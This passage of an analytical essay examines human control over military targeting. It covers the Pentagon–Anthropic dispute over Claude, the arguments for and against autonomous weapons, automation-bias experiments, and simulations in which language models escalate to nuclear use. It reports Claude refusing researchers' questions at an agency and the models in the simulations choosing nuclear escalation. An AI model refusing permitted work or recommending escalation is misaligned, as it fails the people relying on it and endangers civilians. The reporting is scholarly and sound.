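Written policy also leaves open who decides that a system is reliable enough. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over this question in early 2026. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion.

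On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, and the company sued.

Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The word "yet" implies that better systems and tests could answer this objection. Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance rested instead on fundamental rights.

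The Pentagon also appealed to reliability, but it worried that the model would refuse to work. The Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A model that attacks the wrong vehicle and a model that shuts down during a battle are both unreliable, but different tests would reveal the two faults. Making a model stop whenever it is uncertain could guard against the first fault but cause the second.

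Anthropic wanted a contract that kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's term would have left the matter to the law and military policy, and Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons after review. The Pentagon can change the directive, so its current safeguards gave Anthropic no lasting assurance. The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not have the power to set such limits. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Trump's June memorandum likewise requires that no company be able to block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on.

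Neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions, as worded, clearly covers software that proposes targets for an officer to approve. The public dispute was about autonomous attack and surveillance, so it is poor evidence that either side wants people, rather than software, to propose targets.

The courts have divided too. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared a failure during operations and had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as foreign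 sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Steptoe explains that the two decisions do not conflict because, as the courts read the statutes, only the statute in Judge Lin's case requires a bad motive.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. A rehearing would concern the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, so the judges could rule for either side without deciding whether Claude can select targets reliably.

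## Why opposed arguments reach the same two conclusions

Treaties, declarations and directives show what governments will accept, but rarely why. The reasons matter in new cases. If a supporter of autonomous weapons wants people to choose targets because only the commander knows the plan, writing the plan down may satisfy them. An opponent will still object if they think that only a moral agent, someone able to understand and answer for the choice, may decide to kill.

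### Why supporters of autonomy want people at the top

Armed forces already delegate under a theory called mission command. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result wanted and the risk worth taking, and subordinates decide how to achieve that result. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to machines. Hepworth and colleagues would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command" because they think the older term assumes simple machines and people who micromanage them. In the Australian doctrine they follow, mission command requires the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state.

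On this account a person has to supply the intent, which is a reason for humans to make the upper-level decisions. But that reason covers only objectives and limits, because mission command is meant to leave the rest to somebody else. In the radar example, the commander can let a lieutenant find the radars. If a machine did the lieutenant's job well enough, the same reasoning would let the machine nominate them as targets. Hepworth and colleagues are cautious about whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and several of their answers are "yes and no", depending on the context.

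Proportionality gives supporters a reason to involve people more closely in decisions about individual targets. The military advantage of an attack depends on the plan. Destroying a radar is worth a great deal the day before an air raid and almost nothing once the commander has cancelled the raid. A munition might detect the houses around the radar, but it has no information about the cancellation. So someone who thinks machines recognise radars better than people can still want a person to judge the military advantage of destroying each one. One judgement may cover twenty radars, though, if they matter equally and are all in uninhabited areas.

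Wood (2026), who co-wrote *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that setting limits beforehand is a form of control. He imagines a smart thermostat that he can adjust only in the morning. One day it detects his thick sweater and cools his office, making the room too cold for a colleague with a medical condition who comes to a meeting. Wood thinks he controlled the thermostat all along and is at fault for not thinking ahead. Likewise, an operator who fixes a weapon's targets, area and time would control it even if nobody could reach it after launch.

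Wood calls systems used in this way "will-extending" and contrasts them with "will-offloading" ones. The distinction seems to weigh more against targeting software than against the Harpy. The Harpy carries out a decision someone has already made about hostile radars, whereas an officer who asks a program whom to attack has not yet decided. Wood assumes that the people involved act in good faith, but a commander who didn't could set very wide limits and still claim to be exercising control.

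### Why opponents want a moral agent to decide

The opponents' reasons start from concern for the possible victims and accountability for their deaths. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher Tamburrini derive three jobs for people from these reasons. People must catch the weapon's mistakes before civilians are harmed, remain answerable under criminal law, and ensure that decisions about the lives, bodies and property of people in a war come from a moral agent.

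For the last of these reasons, they draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who thinks that even enemies owe each other recognition as persons. When a machine launches an attack, he argues, nobody has decided whether the target should live or die. This reason is strongest for attacks on people and much weaker for attacks on an unoccupied radar. It applies most directly to the strike itself, but it extends to upper-level targeting because, if a person must decide about each killing, software can't make that decision in advance either.

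The argument from responsibility leads to a somewhat different rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. A commander can often be confident that the situation is similar when the weapon is used over a desert, but not over a town, where a mobile radar may move next to a school. If the weapon then hits the school, the commander, the programmers, the manufacturer and the officials who reviewed the weapon may all plead that nobody could have foreseen it. War crimes require intent or knowledge, so possibly nobody would be guilty.

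An officer who approved a name on a list without being able to check why the software had put it there could make the same plea. Under the responsibility argument, the officer must therefore know enough about each nomination, which is more than mission command requires, but software may still make the nomination.

All these reasons rule out a process in which software sets the aims, picks the targets and launches the attack. They lead to different conclusions when software proposes a list of people to target, within a commander's written intent, and an officer approves it after a short look. The list is acceptable under the argument from intent. Under the argument from responsibility, it is acceptable only if the officer could really check it, and under the argument from dignity, only if a person decided about each individual on it.

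### One million people and one vehicle

People on either side can also worry about scale, whatever they think of dignity or command. Suppose software screens a million people for membership of an armed group, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are lawful targets (the figures are invented). If the software flags 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000, it flags 9,500 people correctly and 19,800 wrongly.

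About two in three of the people on the list are not lawful targets, even though the developer could truthfully advertise that the program finds 95% of fighters and clears 98% of everyone else. This is because the program screens 99 other people for every fighter, so the 2% it wrongly lists outnumber the fighters it finds.

A munition that mistakes a lorry for a radar may kill everyone in the lorry and several people on the pavement. Nobody can undo that, but the mistake is limited to that one munition. A wrong nomination has killed nobody yet, and a reviewer with enough time may still catch it. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) cites a press report on Project Maven in which people sign off as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. At that rate one officer could get through all 29,300 nominations in about 366 hours. At half an hour each, they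 would take more than 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Even if reviewers removed nine in ten of the wrong names and none of the right ones, 1,980 people would remain on the list by mistake, about one in six of those left.

A supporter could answer that people make mistakes too. Analysts who wrongly flagged 3% of the 990,000 would do worse than the program. But no headquarters would screen a million people without software, so the program accounts for the length of the list as well as its errors.

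The problem of scale also arises below the upper level. If 5,000 munitions carry the same faulty recognition software, they may all mistake the same model of lorry for a radar. But somebody has to build and launch each munition, and it has to come across such a lorry, whereas software can screen another million people with little extra effort. The argument from scale therefore supports strict control over any software on which many attacks depend. It is a stronger reason to limit error rates and the length of lists, and to give reviewers time, than to insist that people write the lists themselves.

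### Finding a target and following one

Lundgren and Wood, who take no side on whether the weapons are acceptable, compare automation at different stages of an engagement. They consider it much less fraught for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than for a person to track a target that a machine has found. They give this as an example and don't argue for it at length, but it makes sense because a person who identifies a radar has already judged what the object is, and the machine only has to follow it. If the software makes the identification, it may mistake a fishing boat for a target, and a person who then tracks the boat accurately is still following the wrong object.

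The comparison supports human control over the choice of target only indirectly, because in a planned operation, finding targets this way happens at the engagement level. Lundgren and Wood also think that full autonomy in engaging targets and assessing the results raises many concerns that other phases don't, so they don't think automation becomes steadily less troubling as an attack approaches.

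They divide finding into gathering data, assessing it and flagging what looks hostile. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, focuses on the assessment. She discusses agents built on large language models, which plan a task, use other software and sensors, and repeat their steps until they reach a goal. Armed forces could use them for data fusion, combining many feeds and reports into one picture. In her example, a commander says in ordinary words that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent searches all the sensor data, finds a little blue in three camera images that matches the hostage's clothing, and returns a probable answer with its reasoning. With older software, someone had to program the goal in advance.

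To do this the agent has to select sensors, weigh conflicting reports and stop when the evidence is sufficient, which are choices analysts used to make. Davidovic argues that human judgement in this part of the process becomes ineffectual, and that using such agents there is incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgement and control" discussed in Geneva. She admits that it is unclear how far armed forces have got in adopting them. She bases her account of the technology on Lattice, a battle-management platform made by Anduril, but knows of no public evidence that it uses such an agent. She also points to the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which includes plans to use agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

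An officer approving a strike can't easily correct a mistake made during data fusion. Suppose the agent receives emissions from a mobile radar and from a fishing boat's navigation set, and treats them as one object. The officer sees one radar that seems well supported by the data and has no reason to suspect a boat. If the agent has discarded a second radar as noise, nobody will consider attacking it. Early analysis can therefore largely determine which objects a force strikes, even when a person approves every strike. Davidovic's cases are hypothetical, so they can't establish how often this happens. That depends on whether the officer can see the original reports and has time to read them.

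Hepworth and colleagues are much less troubled by similar software, which merges sensor data into a common picture for commanders. They grant that it influences decisions, but argue that every piece of information a commander receives does too. They and Davidovic want human judgement in upper-level targeting, but would probably disagree about whether it remains there once an armed force has automated data fusion.

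Davidovic thinks that some military agents, especially those for data fusion and battle management in lethal operations, can't be used justifiably under present or foreseeable conditions. But she rejects a ban as unrealistic and looks for the next best way to reduce the risks.

### Heller and his critics

An exchange in the Harvard National Security Journal shows how far the two sides' reasons overlap. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. Schwarz and Renic, members of a committee of academics that campaigns for robot arms control, replied in May 2025.

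Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur, argued that a human must "decide afresh" each time force is used, even if a machine would be more accurate. Heller replies that machines apply rules people gave them and don't decide anything themselves, so whoever chose the kinds of people and objects to attack has decided to kill.

Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a weapon is the same as deciding at the moment of attack, since even Heller accepts that nobody can know every target in advance. Heller offers precedents, including the CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a torpedo, and reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that the mine has far less autonomy than the systems that worry them, and that a soldier firing into a wood still understands what it means to kill someone.

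The critics are right that a decision to attack a class of targets doesn't settle whether to attack a particular one, such as the radar beside a block of flats. Their point about understanding what killing means is harder to apply to modern war. Heller observes that a bomber crew's compassion does little for the people 25,000 feet below, and the crew's understanding may do little more.

Heller's other main argument is that people decide badly in combat. They are tired, frightened and angry, and they have biases that training barely reduces. He cites a simulation in which experienced naval officers showed the same biases as trainees. People supervising a weapon may also trust the machine too much or too little. The crew of the USS Vincennes trusted it too little when they ignored correct data that an Iranian airliner was climbing and shot the airliner down. Operators also can't stay fully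 alert for hours, and faster weapons and swarms will make all these problems worse.

He would therefore have people make the decision in the "cooler moments before combat begins". He adopts the engineer M. L. Cummings's idea of "meaningful human certification", in which people choose a lawful target, group or class of targets and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could.

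A supporter's best reason for human control at the upper level is that people decide better there, but this holds only if they have time to think. An officer who approves a target every 45 seconds is making the hurried, intuitive judgements that Heller distrusts, even in a comfortable headquarters. Heller's reasoning, like his critics', therefore counts against rushed approval of machine-made lists. His critics would presumably slow the process down. Heller could accept that too, or he could support removing the officer if tests showed that the software did better alone.

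Schwarz and Renic also examine his evidence about machines. One figure, 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, comes from a company's own material. Another, "nearly 95%" certainty in detecting weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. These figures are poor evidence of how machines would perform on a battlefield with smoke, camouflage and an enemy trying to deceive the sensors. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will outperform people morally "an article of faith".

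However, they don't show that soldiers do better. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and another that it caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. These figures are a reason not to be complacent about human performance, though they don't measure how often soldiers misidentify people. Neither article compares soldiers and machines on the same task in the same conditions.

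### What a passed test permits

Better figures might not have changed Schwarz and Renic's minds, because they also argue that it makes no sense to judge people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness. They would not accept a weapon just because it passed a test, though a failed test would give them another reason to reject it. Heller considers a weapon ready for use once it has passed the right test and has a lawful target. He quotes the ethicist George Lucas, who wants machines to be "safe and reliable" and to follow the law, but doesn't need them to be ethical.

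If a Harpy passed realistic trials over a coast with fishing villages, Heller would have a reason to send it, but many opponents would still object. The agreement on testing adds almost nothing to the position of those who want to ban all autonomous weapons, since they already reject the untested ones along with the rest. It matters more to those who would allow some, such as the ICRC, Amoroso and Tamburrini.

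Amoroso and Tamburrini would look beyond a weapon's overall error rate. They point to image-recognition software that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles when researchers set out to fool it. A weapon could make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still attack a bus that any soldier would have spared. If a Harpy misidentified five signals in a thousand and human operators misidentified twenty, the Harpy would do better by Heller's comparison. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want to know what the five errors were, and would want someone in a position to catch the next one before the weapon attacks.

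Heller adds that the people who certify a weapon can consider how reliably it worked on earlier missions. That makes sense for a weapon already in service, but it can't justify the first mission.

A weapon that keeps learning in the field is an easier case. Lundgren and Wood doubt that anyone could test it properly and consider it worth banning in advance. A supporter of existing law and a treaty campaigner could agree on this for the same reason, as neither would know how the weapon had changed since its last test.

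The two agreed points can also conflict. Heller notes that operators tend to check a machine less as it proves more reliable, so a good test result may weaken the human judgement that both sides want to preserve. It would address Schwarz and Renic's complaint that the systems are brittle, but make more pressing Davidovic's worry that agents will be good enough for people to leave the interpretation to them.

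### The strike itself

The main objection to this common ground is that it leaves out what the two sides disagree about. They could agree on who sets objectives, who approves target lists and how much time reviewers get, and still dispute whether a Harpy may attack a radar that no person has looked at. Agreement on the upper level may even help supporters, since Heller and Wood both argue that people have already made the important decisions and the strike therefore needs no further one.

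The Dutch government took a similar position, that human control at the planning stage is enough, which Amoroso and Tamburrini call the "wider loop" approach. They accept that this can work for targets that planners have located in advance, but it works badly for targets that turn up later. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the munition, can search for up to nine hours, long enough for a mobile radar to move from an empty field to a hospital car park. If an opponent signs a statement about human control over planning that doesn't mention the strike, others may later quote it as a reason for no further limits.

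Amoroso and Tamburrini propose varying the required control by weapon instead of looking for one rule that fits them all. How much they require depends on what the weapon is for (attack or defence, against people or objects), where it operates (with or without civilians nearby) and how it works (whether it can loiter, learn or swarm). They adapt a five-level scale of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

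| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreed exception: planned attacks on targets that people chose earlier, and attacks on people or occupied objects in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas |
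| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | By agreed exception: defence against objects only, such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks within limits set beforehand | Not allowed, unless the area and time are so small that a person has in effect chosen the target |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the default and prohibit any exception that states haven't agreed to allow. The ICRC's proposal also varies with the weapon and its use, but it allows whatever it doesn't prohibit, within limits.

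Their scheme does deal with the strike, and it also replaces one dispute about all autonomous weapons with many smaller ones, some of them easy to settle. Hardly anyone objects to a Phalanx gun that shoots at missiles while a sailor can switch it off, so states could agree on that exception quickly. Amoroso and Tamburrini even thought that the earlier edition of the American directive, which treated supervised defences separately, would do much to enforce human control if it became the legal standard, though they complained that senior officials could override the directive.

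For the Harpy, however, the scheme comes close to a ban. The Harpy is a loitering attack weapon with no link to its operator, who can neither approve nor stop its strikes, so the scheme could allow it only under the narrow exception at level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject even a mode of the British Brimstone missile in which it searches a small "kill box" drawn by its operator, though they call this a borderline case. They mention that an earlier version of Brimstone, which worked only autonomously, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for one that let a person pick the target with a laser. This shows that an armed force may want control over the strike for its own reasons, but it is only one campaign with one set of rules, and a commander facing dozens of mobile radars might choose differently.

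Supporters would therefore give up much of what they want these weapons for, in return for exceptions that other states could refuse. The United States and Russia, which oppose any binding treaty, have little reason to accept that default. Both sides can use the scheme to sort cases, but as a compromise it would require supporters to concede far more than opponents would.

Amoroso and Tamburrini place surprisingly few limits on software that nominates targets. At level 2, which needs no exception, software may propose every target as long as a person chooses among them. They want operators to understand how the system reached its suggestions and to be trained in its limits, and they reject perfunctory control. But they set no minimum time for a choice. Their method could supply one by requiring more minutes per target when the list includes people, or when software rather than an analyst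 found the targets.

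## Experiments on human and machine judgement in military decisions

A person who chooses among targets proposed by software protects civilians only if they notice when a proposal is wrong. People who want humans to keep the upper-level decisions tend to assume that humans will notice, and that machines deciding alone would make worse decisions. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but they have learned far more about people reviewing a machine's advice than about machines deciding alone.

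### West Point cadets and an algorithm's advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both among cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In May 2025 they emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a tiny amount of course credit.

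Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had set the same task for 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. The comparison group was the 702 of these adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy by checking the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures, they judged ten more, with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or fully hidden. Participants gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

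To measure automation bias, the researchers used the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. When the algorithm was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower, apparently because their denominator is all the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, including those in which the advice was right. Cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times, so their confidence interval is wide relative to the estimate.

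Cadets and the public showed nearly the same level of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. If the reported rates are taken at face value, cadets rejected correct advice about eleven times as often as they accepted incorrect advice.

That figure is probably much too high, because the analysis seems to include the many trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. The researchers write that they analysed only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets completed five easier rounds each, and an algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, which makes about 524 trials in total. The analysis includes 516. If the advice was right in half of them, the 229 recorded "rejections" would be almost nine in ten of the trials with good advice. Most of those cadets had probably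 already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when they read that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice independently of the description. The cadets relied on a claim about testing that they couldn't check, which is reasonable if an armed force tests its software properly but dangerous otherwise.

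Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better performance, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets all attended one American academy and answered three years later than the public, when AI tools were more familiar. They were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice. The public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The researchers partly addressed this by adjusting for practice scores, but they did not adjust for country or year.

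### Israeli personnel approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, reports two experiments that resembled target approval more closely than the seven-second aircraft recognition task did. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information removed the difference.

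Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars often assume, without evidence, that officers will approve a machine's recommendations uncritically. His team found no automation bias, though he warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

The comparison shows which source people prefer to believe, but not whether they can spot a wrong target. Officers might approve 80% of the targets that analysts propose and 70% of those that software proposes, and still approve every wrong one. Likewise, an explanation that makes officers more willing to approve recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. However, the abstract, as reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier 2026), reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations.

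A commenter on Schneier's post, summarizing the results, wrote that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Another commenter wondered whether participants were more careful than usual because they knew researchers were studying them.

Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about automation bias. He imagines a human team that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. Armed forces have never attacked everything the law allows, partly because they couldn't find it all. With software that finds far more, officers could judge each target correctly and still cause much greater destruction, so human approval of each target would not remove the danger. He says this argument is theoretical, and an experiment on single approvals can't test it. He and the lawyer Yuval Shany have considered allowing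 software-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, or presuming such strikes unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm.

### Time, fatigue and explanations

The clearest evidence on time pressure comes from outside the armed forces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants matched faces with or without help from a simulated facial-recognition system. Time pressure made unassisted participants less accurate. The system helped at every speed, but most when time was shortest, because participants followed it most then. They did not accept significantly more of its errors when rushed, but the system made so few errors that the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

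At every speed, people using the system were less accurate than the system alone, because they overrode its correct answers more often than they fixed its wrong ones. A supporter of autonomous weapons could cite this as a reason to remove the reviewer, but overall accuracy counts all errors equally. If the software proposes two real radars and a hospital as targets, an officer who rejects all three lowers overall accuracy but may still have done the right thing.

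*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which a robot gave participants random feedback on whom they had identified as an enemy or a civilian ally. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. However, they were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian ally than after identifying someone as an enemy, so bad advice was less likely to make them mistake a civilian for an enemy than an enemy for a civilian.

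Machine advice matters less when people can trust what they see. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran shoot-or-don't-shoot scenarios with and without software that labels people, vehicles and buildings on a screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). In straightforward scenes, the labels made no significant difference to people's decisions. Officers reviewing a distant radar as a possible target usually lack that direct view, so the result is weak evidence about target nomination.

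*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports a study of undersea threat detection in which a system pointed out possible threats. The system did not improve the performance of alert participants. Participants using it maintained their detection performance as they tired, but became more confident in their false alarms. A staff officer near the end of a night shift might likewise defend a mistaken target more firmly than one who has slept.

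The strength of automation bias also depends on who does the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing something close to their real job found much weaker bias or none. This fits the cadets' results and suggests that officers will check more carefully if they have a reason to. Praising headquarters staff for the number of targets they process gives them an incentive to check less carefully.

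According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, explanations help only if checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and the user has an incentive to look for mistakes. An explanation that cites three sources for a radar's position might meet the first condition if the officer can open all three, but a long technical account of how the software weighed them probably would not.

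### Language models in simulated crises

Most tests of machines as military decision-makers put large language models, the programs behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary or real countries. These tests concern decisions about war and nuclear weapons, so they are relevant only to the strategic version of the first supposed agreement, on human decisions in upper-level targeting.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to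 all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or posturing | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The list of options included eight concessions, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one.

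The last column of the table is a poor guide to whether the models chose all-out war, because Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent accidents. These replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Only Gemini started such a war deliberately, and it did so once. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's chart counts the accidents together with the models' own decisions, though Payne's text does explain the difference.

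The most quoted figure, the 95% in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is easy to misread because it refers to signals and threats, which need not involve firing anything. Tactical nuclear use was nearly as common, though. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, put it at 95% of games too.

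Panda and Reddie, who both study war games, don't find the escalation surprising, because models learn from published texts on nuclear strategy, which are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and doubts expressed in private rarely reach the training data. They also think it is a category error to treat games between models as war games, which are meant to study human judgement. But anyone deciding whether to let a model make such choices needs data about models. The bigger problem with Payne's game is that no people played it, so it can't show that people would have done better.

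*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with short multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

The models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers about escalation, far less often than in Payne's games. With threats included, the share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The two experiments differ too much to tell which is closer to how a model would behave in a crisis. Payne's models could provoke each other over many turns and had a game to win, while the benchmark's models answered one question at a time.

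The benchmark's most useful result for a headquarters is that the models often gave inconsistent answers. All five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this inconsistency comes from the test itself, since the researchers shuffled the options and used a setting that leaves randomness in the answers. Even so, a commander who asked one of these models for advice only once would not learn that it might recommend something else if asked again. Consistency did not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and chose nuclear use most often.

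The fixed options hid some of what the models would have advised. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and each time proposed conditional cooperation. The researchers had no human answers to compare with any of these results. The scenarios also had no correct answers, so the benchmark can show how models differ but not which of them decides well.

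Older studies had found similar behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which five models ran eight imaginary countries through a 14-day crisis, and all five were prone to sudden escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones. According to Payne, another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options. This is the nearest thing here to a direct comparison of people and machines, but the models are now old, and being more aggressive than an expert is not always wrong.

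### What the reviewer needs besides authority

None of these experiments had people and machines choose targets from the same intelligence, so the case for keeping people in charge of upper-level targeting can't rest on proof that machines decide worse. The experiments on reviewers are more useful because they suggest what a person needs to review a decision rather than just approve it.

Independent information probably matters most. The West Point cadets could look at the aircraft and see that the algorithm was wrong, but an officer may see only what the software has passed on, as in Davidovic's data-fusion cases. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* and a commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) raise the same concern, and the commentary adds that the option of not striking may never reach the reviewer. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but the experiments could hardly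 have detected this problem, because the researchers gave participants the thing they were supposed to judge.

Extra time could help officers a lot if they have the original reports to check the proposal against, since people followed the face-matching system much more when rushed. Without anything to check against, the extra time is of little use. Training may also help, but this is less certain. Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident, so a short course could make officers trust AI too much.

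A real headquarters differs from these experiments in ways that could make mistakes less or more likely. Lawyers, analysts and other officers may catch a mistake that one person misses. But the cadets' algorithm was wrong half the time, while good targeting software might rarely be wrong, and Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate. They also point out that standing procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Even well-trained officers would then approve bad targets, because they were following orders.

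Researchers could test much of this by giving experienced targeting staff long target lists with a few planted errors, and varying the time per target and access to the original intelligence. If staff given half an hour per target and the original reports caught most of the errors, but staff given 45 seconds and a summary caught few, a rule that requires only a human decision would be too weak.

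## What testing can and cannot establish

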